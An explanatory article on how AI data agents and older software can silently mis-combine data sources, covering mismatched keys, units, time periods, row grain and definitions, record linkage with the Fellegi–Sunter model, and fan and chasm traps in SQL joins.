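# Detecting mismatched time periods, units, levels of detail and definitions when AI agents combine data sources

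## Combining data sources and how a wrong combination can pass unnoticed

Data integration combines data from separate sources so that all of them can be used to answer a single question. A hospital, for example, combines admission records with laboratory results. Programmers have long written the code for this by hand, and data agents now write it too. A data agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that queries data with tools, computes on the results and may take actions based on them.

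*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in data agents, includes querying, retrieving, transforming, joining and summarizing data among their tasks, as well as acting on it. The tutorial *Data Agents* (2026) gives a broader range of tasks, including cleaning data and tuning a database's settings. Both works describe a scale of autonomy. Towards the top of that scale, the agent chooses which sources to join, and no person inspects each step.

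Two data sources can be joined even when their figures aren't comparable. One may cover the calendar year and the other the tax year, or one may count households and the other people. The combined table looks clean, but the figures computed from it are wrong, and the agent may use them to make payments, place orders or write reports.

### Tables, keys and joins

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in one table and its customers in another.

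Orders:

| order_no | customer_no | date | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | C1 | 3 March | 40 |
| 502 | C1 | 9 March | 25 |
| 503 | C2 | 9 March | 60 |

Customers:

| customer_no | name | town |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Ana Ruiz | Leeds |
| C2 | Ben Okoro | York |

Each row of the orders table records one order, and each column holds one kind of information about it. A key is a column, or group of columns, whose values uniquely identify each row of a table. The key of the orders table is order_no, and the key of the customers table is customer_no. The orders table also has a customer_no column, but it is not a key there because Ana's number appears in two rows.

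A join combines rows from two tables that have the same values in chosen columns. Joining the shop's tables on customer_no attaches a town to every order, and adding up the amounts by town gives 65 for Leeds and 60 for York. A data agent can write this query in a few lines of SQL, the standard database query language. If the shop also lets the agent buy stock, the agent may then split next month's purchases between the two towns in the ratio 65 to 60.

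### Facts that a value does not show

The 65 for Leeds depends on four facts that appear nowhere in the number.

One is the grain of the table it came from, meaning what a single row stands for. The orders table has one row per order. A table with the columns customer, date and amount could hold one row per purchase or one row per customer per day. Karayannidis (2026), in *Grain Theory*, makes the general point that people declare a grain after studying what the data describe and cannot simply read it off the columns.

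For money, the unit includes the currency and any scale factor, such as thousands. The time period is the date or stretch of time the value refers to. The definition determines what counts towards the value, such as whether "amount" includes sales tax and whether a later refund reduces it. A semantic mismatch occurs when someone treats two values as the same kind of quantity although their definitions differ.

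Metadata, the description that accompanies data, can supply these facts. *A Metadata Approach to Resolving Semantic Conflicts* (Siegel and Madnick, 1991) shows why it matters with a table of two share prices. IBM, traded in New York, is listed at 115.25, which is the latest trade price in US dollars. Telecom SP, traded in Madrid, is listed at 1107.25, which is the latest nominal price in pesetas. The "Trade-Price" column thus mixes two currencies and two definitions of price, and a reader can tell which apply to each figure only by knowing the conventions of each exchange.

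In *Using Semantic Values to Facilitate Interoperability Among Heterogeneous Information Systems*, Siegel, Sciore and Rosenthal (1993) list the currency, source, precision, accuracy, scale factor and status as things a user would need to know about a price such as 101.25. They found that this knowledge is often "buried deep in system manuals or users' minds". It can also go out of date without any visible change to the data. If a supplier that has always quoted prices in French francs switches to another currency, the column keeps the same name and type.

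### What database software checks

PostgreSQL, an open-source database system, handles a query in stages. According to its manual, the parser first applies fixed rules about SQL syntax, without looking anything up in the database's catalogue. The next stage identifies the tables, functions and operators the query refers to, so a misspelled table name or an attempt to multiply a date by a name produces an error. The database also enforces rules its owner has declared, such as that no two rows may share a key. But amounts in pesetas and dollars are both stored as numbers, so PostgreSQL adds them without raising an error.

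Siegel and colleagues proposed attaching a context to each value, so that software can compare two contexts before it compares two numbers. For example, conventional databases exchange only the number 3, but with the currency "yen" and the scale factor 1,000 attached, it denotes 3,000 yen. Siegel and colleagues also considered giving every currency its own data type, so that adding dollars to yen would fail in the way that multiplying a date by a name does. They rejected this because meaning has several dimensions at once, and each combination, such as "thousand yen", would need its own type. With 20 currencies, 4 scale factors and 3 kinds of price, there would already be 240 types.

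A query on mismatched sources still runs, and whether anyone notices the error depends on its size. If the York branch entered pence where Leeds entered pounds, York would show sales of 6,000 instead of 60, and the shopkeeper would probably notice. If York's amounts included a 20% sales tax and Leeds's did not, York would show 60 where the comparable figure is 50, and the ranking of the towns would still look ordinary. Karayannidis observes that spotting an inflated amount requires knowing what the figure should be. Tests on small samples may not help, because some faults change the result only when the data grow.

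### Research on differences of meaning since the 1980s

Doan and Halevy (2004), in *Semantic Integration Research in the Database Community*, trace the problem to the early 1980s, when researchers began to merge independently designed schemas (the layouts of tables and columns). In *The Many Forms of a Single Fact*, Kent (1988) listed 36 ways to store one simple fact, which salesman serves which territory, and added that severe differences remain even between databases that run on the same product. Sheth and Larson (1990) defined "semantic heterogeneity" as a conflict over the meaning, interpretation or purpose of overlapping data. Siegel and Madnick (1991) proposed defining what data mean in both the source and the receiving program with rules that software could compare. According to the tutorial *Managing Semantic Heterogeneity in Databases*, database systems had essentially solved the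 management of large volumes of related data on one platform, but many problems remained once two databases had to work together.

Much of the difficulty in detecting mismatches comes from having little evidence of what the data mean. Doan and Halevy write that the people who created the data have often retired or forgotten the details, and that the documentation tends to be sketchy and outdated. Column names are poor guides to meaning. In a table of houses, "area" may be a location or a number of square feet. When the telecommunications company GTE set out to integrate 40 databases with 27,000 columns, its planners estimated that finding and documenting the matches without the original developers would take more than 12 person-years. *Semantic Heterogeneity*, a University of Washington project description, says that only a schema's designers fully understand what the data mean, and that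 a program with the schema and some surrounding information can at best approximate that understanding. A language model has far more general knowledge than the programs of that time, but it still cannot recover an unwritten convention from column names and sample rows.

### Five places where a combination can fail

An agent that combines two sources relies on five assumptions, roughly in the order below.

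1. Which records belong together: the join must pair records of the same person or thing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, describes an identifier column that exists in two tables but holds an account number in one and a service identifier in the other.
2. What a row stands for: the two tables must have levels of detail that a join can combine without repeating or losing amounts. If the shop's customers table had one row per delivery address and Ana had two addresses, the join would count her orders twice and Leeds would show 130, an error known as a fan trap.
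3. Which period a value covers: the values must refer to the same time, and to the time that the question is about. When the testers behind *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and supplied a figure from the 2011 census, three agents took it as current.
4. Which unit a value uses: amounts must share a unit and a scale before anyone adds or compares them. The Madrid and New York share prices add up to 1222.50, which is an amount in no currency.
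5. How a value is defined: figures with the same name must count the same things. If a statistical office starts to include military personnel in its unemployment figures, a series that spans the change can shift although nobody has gained or lost a job.

The order matters because each check depends on the ones before it. Converting two amounts to the same currency is of little use if they belong to different customers. One combination can fail in several places, and the errors may multiply or offset each other. For example, a join that loses half of the sales and doubles the rest can return the correct grand total but the wrong share for every town. Among the cases described later, the most serious public consequences came from a failure in the third place, when Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme averaged yearly incomes over fortnights.

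### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that a system produces without an error message or warning. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman, 2026) gives the example of a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 share index. For each date, the file has one string of company symbols separated by commas. An agent that expects one symbol per column may try several ways of reading the file and give up, which makes the failure obvious. An agent with the same misunderstanding may instead take the first symbol from each string and produce a normal-looking table that follows a single company instead of the index. People may then build weeks of analysis on that table before anyone checks it.

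Chen and Arifuzzaman call an error silent when the agent gives no caveat, meaning a statement that a named flaw in the data may affect the result. A wrong figure with the right caveat is still wrong, but the caveat warns the reader.

An agent's work can pass initial checks and still be wrong. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined agents' work on 150 tasks and found 252 cases that passed two levels of checks but failed a deeper one. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. The researchers chose the tasks to collect many kinds of failure, so these counts don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

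Crashes and wrong answers should also be counted separately. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tested data-processing code that agents wrote for records that may arrive late, twice or out of order. A one-paragraph warning about these hazards cut the silent failures of one model, Sonnet, from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its total failures fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The warned model mostly protected its tables by declaring keys, which made the database stop the program whenever a duplicate arrived. Such a program would inconvenience the shop by giving it no figure, but would not lead it to buy stock based on a false one.

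### Noticing, correcting and declining to act

Three abilities help an agent avoid harm from a mismatch, and an agent can have one without the others. Noticing means recognizing, without a prompt from the user, that two sources do not fit together. Correcting means producing the right figure despite the mismatch. Declining to act means withholding an answer or action, or asking a person, when the available information does not allow a correction.

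In the shop, an agent might notice that York's amounts are about a hundred times those of Leeds, find a note that the York branch records pence, and divide by 100. If it suspects that York's amounts include tax but can't find a document that confirms or rules this out, it has no basis for correcting them. It can report the sums with a caveat, but it should not place the stock order.

Chen and Arifuzzaman separate noticing a hazard from correcting it by giving agents the same data with different instructions, one version that names the hazard and one that doesn't. The difference in results shows how much an agent depends on being told about the hazard. They also score the correctness of the data and the caveats separately, because an agent can return the right values without mentioning any hazard, or list every hazard and still return wrong values.

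*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) instead places a program between the agent and its tools. The program alters what a tool returns but leaves the underlying data untouched. The researchers then record whether the agent adopts the false value, checks it, or recovers the true answer. In 119 tasks, the altered value changes the conclusion. Each of these tasks has a scripted route back through the raw data, so missing information cannot explain an agent's failure.

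False alarms can also cause errors. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark for data agents, one agent reached a correct answer, then read a hint that concerned other questions and warned of damaged join keys, and replaced its answer with a wrong one.

A small synthetic experiment by Ahmed gives the clearest illustration of declining to answer. Two systems received the same 21 questions, already translated into a structured form. One ran every query directly. The other first checked permissions, identities and joins, and could refuse or abstain. On the questions that both answered, each was right 90% of the time. Over all 21 questions, with a proper refusal counted as a success, the direct system scored 0.43 and the checking system 0.95, and the number of confidently wrong answers fell from eight to none. Part of that gain came from refusing users who lacked permission,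 which is unrelated to mismatched data. Still, the experiment shows that two systems can compute answers equally well but differ greatly in how reliably they decline when they should.

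## Linking records that belong to the same person or thing

The shop in the earlier example could attach a town to every order because both its tables used the same customer numbers. Suppose it now buys a list of loyalty-card holders from another retailer and wants to know which of them are already its customers. The list gives surnames, birth dates and towns but no customer numbers, so the shop has to use those fields to work out which entry, if any, is Ana Ruiz. Statisticians call this task record linkage, while computer scientists mostly call it entity matching or entity resolution.

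A false match links records of different people or things, and a missed match leaves records of the same person or thing unlinked. Software doesn't report either error because it has no list of correct links to check its own against.

### From raw records to compared pairs

A linkage program first standardizes the fields, so that "RUIZ, Ana" and "Ana Ruiz" have the same form. Skipping this step causes missed matches even when the sources share an identifier. The benchmark *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* includes badly formatted join keys.

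Next, the program selects the pairs of records to compare. Two files of 10,000 records make 100 million possible pairs, so most programs compare only the pairs that agree on something, such as birth year. This is called blocking, and it avoids most of the comparisons. But if a clerk typed 1948 instead of 1984 in one of Ana's records, the program never compares her two records, and no later step can recover the match.

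The program then compares each remaining pair field by field and records whether the values agree, differ or are missing. It uses these results to compute a score, which determines whether it links the pair.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The usual way of scoring pairs dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, published *A Theory for Record Linkage*. Their mathematical model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing mistakes. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

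A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. A field that differs adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is a match. For the shop, invented but plausible values would give these points:

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
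| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −4.3 |
| Town | 0.80 | 0.05 | +4.0 | −2.2 |

Agreement on a birth date adds the most points because two strangers rarely share one. Fellegi and Sunter also let the points depend on the value, so agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one. A missing surname adds no points.

The score still has to overcome the rarity of matches. If both files list the same 10,000 people, only one pair in 10,000 is a match, and a pair needs about 13.3 points just to reach even odds. The shop might link every pair above 18 points, reject every pair below 8 and send the rest to a person:

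| What agrees | Score | Chance of a match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 23.7 | 99.9% | Link |
| Surname and birth date, not town | 17.5 | 95% | Human review |
| Birth date and town, not surname | 13.9 | 61% | Human review |
| Surname and town, not birth date | 6.2 | 0.7% | No link |

The chances in the third column depend on how many people the files share. If only 500 people appear in both, a pair needs about 17.6 points to reach even odds, and the chance for the customer who moved to another town drops from 95% to 47%, even though the score is the same. An agent that reuses a threshold from one pair of files on another pair can therefore make many more errors.

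Fellegi and Sunter proved that once an organization has set a limit on each kind of error, no other rule based on the same comparisons leaves fewer pairs undecided than a rule of this form. They wanted few undecided pairs because manual review is expensive. An organization that accepts more errors can move the two thresholds toward each other until they meet and no pairs are left to review. An agent that has to finish a join without asking anyone must also decide every pair, whether or not its owner chose the resulting error rates.

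Adding up the points is valid only if mismatches in different fields are independent of each other. Among records that belong to the same person, for example, a mismatch in the name must not make a mismatch in the address more likely. But a woman who marries may change her surname and town in the same month. Her two records then agree only on birth date, and the program subtracts points twice for a single event. The pair scores 7.7, just under the shop's lower threshold, so the program doesn't link them. It will tend to miss other people who change name and address together.

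### Small error rates and large numbers of pairs

A tiny error rate per pair can still matter because there are so many pairs. Two files of 10,000 records each form 100 million pairs, so a program that wrongly links one non-matching pair in a million makes about 100 false links. If it also makes 10,000 true links, about 1% of the links are false. But if the files share only 500 people, the same 100 false links make up a sixth of the linked table, even if the program finds all 500.

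Agreement on several fields can also be weak evidence that two records belong to the same person. In *FlexRL*, Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026) linked the 2012 and 2014 waves of the Bank of Italy's household survey for the region of Emilia-Romagna. The files had 1,479 and 1,524 people, with 898 in both. The true links were known, so they could count the errors. They first linked every pair that agreed on birth year, region of birth, sex, marital status and occupation, much as a SQL join on those five columns would. This found 710 of the 898 true links, along with 3,494 false ones, so 83% of the linked rows combined two different people.

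Specialized linkage packages balanced false links against missed ones differently on the same data. With its default settings, diyar returned no false links but found only 20 true ones. FlexRL, the researchers' own package, found 297 true links and 103 false ones. Whatever the threshold, the five fields don't contain enough information to identify most of these people.

### How false matches weaken a relationship

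Suppose the loyalty-card list includes household income, and the shop wants to know how yearly spending rises with income. Write X for income, which comes from the list, and Y for spending, which comes from the shop. With correct links, the slope of the regression line is

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X),

where the covariance measures how far X and Y rise and fall together and the variance measures how widely X is spread. Now let a share λ of the links be right, and let each wrong link attach the spending of a randomly chosen other person. For the right links the covariance is unchanged. For the wrong ones it is zero on average, because a stranger's spending has nothing to do with this household's income. The incomes themselves are the same as before, so Var(X) doesn't change, and the expected slope is

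[λ · Cov(X, Y) + (1 − λ) · 0] / Var(X) = λβ.

If customers really spend £20 more for every extra £1,000 of income and 90% of the links are right, the shop will on average estimate £18. With 60% right, it will estimate £12 on average, and it may conclude that income hardly matters. Collecting more data of the same quality will make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan studied the effect of such mismatches in 1965. Scheuren and Winkler (1993), in *Regression analysis of data files that are computer matched*, updated that work with newer methods for estimating the probability that a link is right. Their adjustments did well in simulations, though they described the results as preliminary. Lahiri and Larsen, in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (2005), derived an estimator that is correct on average if the analyst knows the probability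 that each pair is a true link.

In the simple case above, the correction is to divide the slope by λ. The analyst can estimate λ by checking a random sample of links by hand. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) uses such audits in its simulations, separately for each block of records, and caps the estimate slightly below 1 to avoid excessive optimism when nearly all the links are right.

The derivation depends on the wrong links being random, and they seldom are. Robach and colleagues point out that the fields used for linking are often demographic and therefore related to whatever the analyst is studying. A program that confuses two customers has probably confused people of the same age from the same town, who may well have similar incomes and spend similar amounts. The general formula then replaces the zero with the slope among the false links:

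expected slope = λ · (slope among true links) + (1 − λ) · (slope among false links).

If the slope among the false links is £10 and λ is 0.9, the shop finds a slope of £19. Dividing by 0.9 gives about £21.10, which is more than the true £20.

*Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) used a simulation to test several corrections for mismatched records when the chance of a mismatch depended on the data. The simulation had 1,000 linked observations and average mismatch rates between 4.5% and 21.6%. Every correction gave better estimates than ignoring the mismatches, but the results show that a correction can fix one coefficient and leave others in the same model wrong. All the corrections recovered the effect of one variable, x, almost exactly. Only the new method, which allows for this dependence, came close to the true values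 for the effect of a second variable and for how the effect of x varied with it.

### Missed matches that fall unevenly on groups

Missed matches remove rows instead of corrupting them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 200 who return to hospital. If the linkage misses 2% of the returning patients in the first group and 15% in the second, the linked data contain 196 and 170 returning patients. The second group now looks healthier, but the formula makes no correction because every link is correct and λ equals 1.

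In England's hospital statistics, fixed rules assign each record a patient number, and analysts treat records with the same number as one person. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested those rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units, for which a separate register already held carefully checked patient numbers. The rules wrongly linked 176 of 77,810 true non-matches (0.2%). They missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%), mostly because they required exact agreement. In 840 of the missed matches, the sex, birth date, hospital and the hospital's own patient number all agreed, but the national health number and the postcode differed or were missing.

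As a result, the readmission rate was 3.8% too low, at 51.2% instead of 53.2%. More seriously, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.59 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. They were also 3.10 times as high where the record had no measure of local deprivation, usually because the postcode was missing. False matches were also more common among Black and Asian patients. Differences in readmissions between ethnic groups would therefore reflect differences in the quality of their records as well as in their health.

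How much missed links matter depends on the question. The Swiss National Cohort links census records to later deaths. *Impact of unlinked deaths and coding changes on mortality trends* (Schmidlin, Clough-Gorr and colleagues, 2013) found that 5.4% of about 1.05 million deaths between 1990 and 2007 had no link. For the years from 2001, the figure was 12.2% for foreigners and 4.7% for Swiss citizens. An unlinked death lowers the calculated mortality rate in two ways, because the death isn't counted and the person is still counted as alive for the rest of the study. At ages 85 and over, the linked data understated mortality by 9.6% on average and by up to 17.9% in a single year. But adding the missing deaths back barely changed comparisons within the linked data, such as the relative risk of dying for people with more or less education.

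The researchers added the unlinked deaths back by matching each one to a plausible census record, with the same sex, a similar age and, where possible, the same nationality and canton. If several records fitted, they chose one at random. Many of these links must have joined different people, but the mortality rates at ages 85 and over then came within 2% of the official ones. Such links are good enough for counting deaths by age and sex, but they can't show whether a particular person has died.

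Linkage rates are often, but not always, lower for minorities. The systematic review *Data Linkage* covered 14 studies that compared ethnic groups. Seven found lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In an Australian study, the records of Australian-born mothers were linked less often because these mothers more often used private hospitals, which lacked their full names. The bias usually comes from how an institution records people, so an agent cannot predict its direction from general knowledge about disadvantaged groups. An agent may be able to reduce the bias by estimating m, the probability that an identifier agrees when two records truly match, separately for groups whose records have different error rates. In the simulations in *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, match weights that allowed for such differences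 reduced the bias.

Sometimes the absence of a link is used as information. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* gives the example of a disease register, where a missed match makes a sick person look healthy. Similarly, if the shop's agent checks customers against a list of people who have refused marketing, a missed match makes it treat someone who refused as someone it can email.

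### Measuring linkage quality and passing it on

Two measures of linkage quality are enough for most purposes. Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the program finds. Positive predictive value is the share of the program's links that are correct, which is λ in the slope formula. Calculating either measure requires a set of pairs already known to be matches or non-matches.

Creating such a set takes a lot of work. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Fellegi–Sunter model on four Indiana health databases, using 62,000 record pairs reviewed by hand. Two reviewers judged each pair, and a third settled the 3.9% on which they disagreed. Across age groups and databases, positive predictive value stayed above 0.88, but sensitivity ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, which a single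 average would have hidden. The breakdown by race is incomplete because it includes only pairs in which both records gave the same race. Accuracy varied most among pairs with missing or conflicting fields.

Many projects have no such reference set. Lauren, Gareta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing integration of administrative databases in South Africa's HIV program*, write that this is why linkage error rates are rarely reported. Only 10% of their own records had a national identity number to check against, and those records were not typical of the rest, so the researchers had to adjust their estimates.

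A linkage program's scores can also be used to estimate its error rate. If the program gives each of a set of links a 95% chance of being right, about 5% of them should be wrong. This takes no extra work, but the estimate is reliable only if the model is accurate. In the Italian survey, at a threshold of 0.86, Robach and colleagues estimated from the scores that 2% of links were false, when the true figure was 16%. They had expected a bias, because the model treats occupation and sex as independent and in these data they are not. Their alternative is to add invented people to one of the files and count how many the program links to somebody, since every such link must be false. That method gave an estimate of 10%, which is closer but still too low.

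A stricter threshold can also distort results. Robach and colleagues used the linked survey to relate the retirement age people expected when asked in 2014 to the age they had given in 2012. At a threshold of 0.55, false links distorted the slope. At 0.99, nearly all the links were right, but the people who remained were unusual, which also distorted the slope. A threshold of 0.86 came closer to the true result, although it kept only 282 links and found only 26% of the true matches. The researchers chose 0.86 as the point where the linked people began to differ sharply from those in the original files. Nobody has yet tested how reliable this rule of thumb is.

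People who use linked data often get none of this information. Researchers who receive England's hospital statistics see the patient number but not the names, birth dates or postcodes behind it, and before Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, nobody had measured how often the number was wrong. To a data agent, the patient number looks like any other key. To judge whether the table suits a question, the agent would need each link's score, the threshold for accepting links, the estimated share of false links, and a comparison of linked and unlinked records by group. If these are provided as separate columns or metadata, the agent can at least drop the doubtful links and check whether its answer changes.

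### Language models as matchers

Records may list the same diagnosis as "hypertension", "high blood pressure" or "HTN", and comparing characters cannot establish that these terms mean the same thing. Moslemi, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Heterogeneity in Entity Matching*, a survey of how records of one thing can differ. They separate differences of form, such as file format and column layout, from differences of meaning, which include terminology, context, timing and level of detail. Language models help most with terminology, and can often match records from an instruction and a few examples, without thousands of labelled pairs. But they report that even recent deep-learning matchers, which do well on standard benchmarks, lose much of their accuracy on data with other layouts or meanings.

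Mismatched levels of detail are harder to detect, because two records can be closely related without being the same thing. One source may record a location as "USA" and another as "California". A language model will immediately recognize that the two are related, and may therefore link them as if they were the same place.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EcoTable*, examined errors of this kind in a system that combines tables to answer questions in plain language. A small, cheap model first estimates which tables could be joined. A large language model then checks the promising candidates, which limits the expensive comparisons much as blocking does for records. Finally, the large model writes code that brings the columns into a common form. The researchers reviewed 100 errors by hand and sorted them by cause for three models, all of them older than today's leading ones:

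| Task | Cause of error | GPT-4o | Qwen3Max | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a join | Misread meaning | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Checking a join | Missing specialist knowledge | 32% | 47% | 55% |
| Transforming values | Misread meaning | 55% | 70% | 67% |
| Transforming values | Missing specialist knowledge | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| Transforming values | Faulty code | 13% | 9% | 8% |

Faulty code, which stops with an error message, caused at most 13% of the errors in transforming values. The percentages here are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often each model failed.

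In one case, a factory table listed internal part numbers and a vendor table listed supplier part numbers. The columns had similar names and both contained values such as "PN-8832", so the model might treat them as joinable, although the numbers came from unrelated systems. In Fellegi–Sunter terms, treating the columns as joinable amounts to assuming that u is tiny, as it is for a true identifier. When two companies number their parts in the same style, coincidences are common, and each one produces a false match. The opposite error also occurred. A model could reject a correct join between a column containing the code "541511" and one containing "Computer Programming" because it failed to connect the code with its meaning.

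Company names caused a subtler error. One table listed "Alphabet Inc" and another listed the vendor "Google Cloud LLC". Google Cloud belongs to Alphabet, so the model wrote code that replaced the subsidiary's name with the parent's. The two are separate legal entities in tax filings, so the combined table wrongly added their financial records together. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors partly to language models favouring broad similarity over the exact identity that a join needs. Older systems have trouble with company names too, and Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme had to match employers' names.

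A prompt that allows only "match" or "no match" makes this worse, because it removes the middle category that Fellegi and Sunter reserved for human review. Adding "unsure" to the prompt restores that category, but it may not catch the Alphabet error, since the model's information about the two companies was correct and it lacked only a decision about what counts as one company for the question at hand. An investor measuring how much a portfolio depends on Alphabet should count Google Cloud as part of it, and an accountant checking tax filings should not. The combined table can serve both if it keeps the legal entity and the parent group in separate columns, but if the code overwrites the subsidiary's name, only the group total is left.

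## Joining tables whose rows describe different levels of detail

Totals can be wrong even when every record is linked correctly. Suppose Ana Ruiz, customer C1, spends £150 with the shop on 12 March. One table records revenue, with a row for each combination of customer, day and sales channel. Another records units sold, with a row for each combination of customer, day and product.

Revenue:

| customer | day | channel | revenue |
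|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12 March | web | 100 |
| C1 | 12 March | store | 50 |

Units:

| customer | day | product | units |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12 March | tea | 1 |
| C1 | 12 March | coffee | 2 |
| C1 | 12 March | mugs | 3 |

A manager asks a data agent for revenue and units per customer per day. Both tables have customer and day columns, so the agent joins on those two and adds up the rest. Karayannidis opens *Grain Theory* with a query of this form. The join pairs each revenue row with each units row for the same customer and day:

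| channel | product | revenue | units |
|---|---|---|---|
| web | tea | 100 | 1 |
| web | coffee | 100 | 2 |
| web | mugs | 100 | 3 |
| store | tea | 50 | 1 |
| store | coffee | 50 | 2 |
| store | mugs | 50 | 3 |

Revenue now sums to 450 instead of 150, and units to 12 instead of 6. This is a fan trap, like the one that counted Ana's orders twice when she had two delivery addresses. The final result still has one row for Ana on 12 March, as the manager asked, so checking its shape would not reveal the error. An agent that uses the unit total to restock will order twice what the shop sold.

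### Why small tests pass and how to repair the query

Suppose that for one day a customer has *a* revenue rows that add up to *A* and *b* units rows that add up to *B*. The join produces *a* × *b* rows. Each revenue row appears *b* times and each units row appears *a* times, so the totals become *b* × *A* and *a* × *B*. For Ana, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. If a programmer tests the query on a customer who bought one product through one channel, both factors are 1 and the totals are right.

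The factors differ between customers, so dividing the grand total afterwards won't fix it. If Ben Okoro also spends £150 that day, on one product through one channel, the query shows £450 for Ana and £150 for Ben, and Ana appears to bring in 75% of the revenue instead of half. Ratios can be wrong too. Ana's revenue per unit comes out at £37.50 instead of £25.

Adding up only the distinct values gives the wrong total when separate rows have the same value. If the web and the store had each taken £75, the sum would be £75 instead of £150. The method works in this example, where 100 + 50 is 150 and 1 + 2 + 3 is 6, because no value repeats within either sum.

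The reliable fix is to aggregate each table before joining them. The revenue table then has one row for Ana's day, with revenue of 150, and the units table has one row, with 6 units, so the join matches one row to one row. The result loses the breakdown by channel and product, but the manager didn't ask for that breakdown.

### Rows that have no match

Aggregating first doesn't prevent the opposite error, called a chasm trap, in which a join drops rows that have no match in the other table and later sums are too small. Suppose the warehouse has not yet entered the units for Ben's purchase. SQL's ordinary join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables, so it drops Ben's row and the day's revenue comes out as £150 instead of £300.

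An outer join keeps unmatched rows and leaves the missing fields empty. Ben's £150 is back in the total, but his units are unknown, not zero. An agent that now divides £300 by the 6 recorded units gets £50 per unit, which is wrong because the £300 includes Ben's £150 but the 6 units don't include his.

Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023), in *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them*, give an example with four purchases. One of them, worth 30, has no payment method on record. An inner join with the table of payment methods drops it, and revenue falls from 70 to 40. An outer join restores the 30. But the fourth purchase is of an item missing from the price table, so even the total of 70 leaves out a sale.

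An analyst who avoids dropping data in a join can end up counting it twice. *Controlling the Correctness of Aggregation Operations During Sessions of Interactive Analytic Queries* (Simon, Amann and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an analyst wants store sales and population for each US state in 2018. The analyst first attaches each city's population to its sales. Palo Alto has no store, so its 66,000 people drop out and California's population comes to 1,091,000 instead of 1,157,000. (The paper's table shows 1,089,000 because it uses the 2017 figure for one city.) The analyst then tries adding up the population by state instead and attaching the state total to each city's sales. California has two cities with stores, so a sum over cities counts its whole population twice. The figures are correct only when the analyst totals both tables by state before joining them.

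### Which figures can be added up

Some sums are wrong even without a join. Lenz and Shoshani, in a 1997 paper that Simon and colleagues analyse in detail, sorted measures into three types according to how they relate to time:

| Type | Examples | Sum over customers or places? | Sum over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow: an amount accumulated over a period | Sales, units sold | Yes | Yes |
| Stock: a level at one moment | Account balance, population | Yes | No |
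| Value per unit | Price, unemployment rate | No | No |

A bank can add up the balances of different customers on one day, but adding up one customer's balances across days gives the wrong total. A customer who has £200 in an account on each of seven days has £200, not £1,400. For a week, the bank can report the last balance or the average.

To combine ratios, an agent has to go back to the numbers they came from. Suppose Ana's £100 on the web came from four orders and her £50 in the store from one. Her average order is £25 on the web and £50 in the store. The average of the two averages is £37.50, but she spent £150 on five orders, which is £30 per order. The correct formula weights each average mᵢ by the number of orders nᵢ behind it:

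overall average = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂) / (n₁ + n₂) = (4 × 25 + 1 × 50) / 5 = 30.

An agent can't compute the overall average from a table that holds only group averages, so anyone who publishes averages for others to combine should also publish the number of records in each group.

Distinct counts have a similar problem. On 12 March, Ana was the only customer on the web channel and the only customer in the store, so adding the two channels' counts gives two customers instead of one.

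### When a summary can replace the original rows

An agent often works from a summary because the detailed rows are too numerous or unavailable. Lenz and Shoshani asked when this is safe, and called a summary summarizable if aggregating it further gives the same result as aggregating the original rows. Monthly sales totals are summarizable because adding up twelve months gives the same figure as adding up every sale in the year. The two steps can use different functions. For example, to get a yearly number of orders, a program counts orders by month and then sums the counts.

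As Simon and colleagues restate them, the conditions are:

1. Disjointness: the groups must not overlap. Customers by channel fail because Ana belongs to both channels.
2. Completeness: the groups must cover everything that the total is about, and every lower-level group must belong to a higher one. A city with no region on record drops out of the regional totals.
3. An applicable function: the calculation must suit the type of measure and the dimension, so a program may not sum balances over time.

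Lenz and Thalheim (2009), in *A Formal Framework of Aggregation*, add that SQL's aggregation functions assume disjointness, completeness and no empty values. SQL runs the calculation even when these conditions don't hold.

Simon and colleagues find part of the completeness condition unclear, because it doesn't specify where the list of "everything" comes from. The test also doesn't need that part. If a store never reported its sales, they are missing from both the original rows and the summary, so the two calculations still agree. Summarizability therefore protects against errors made while summarizing, but a total can pass the test and still omit a store.

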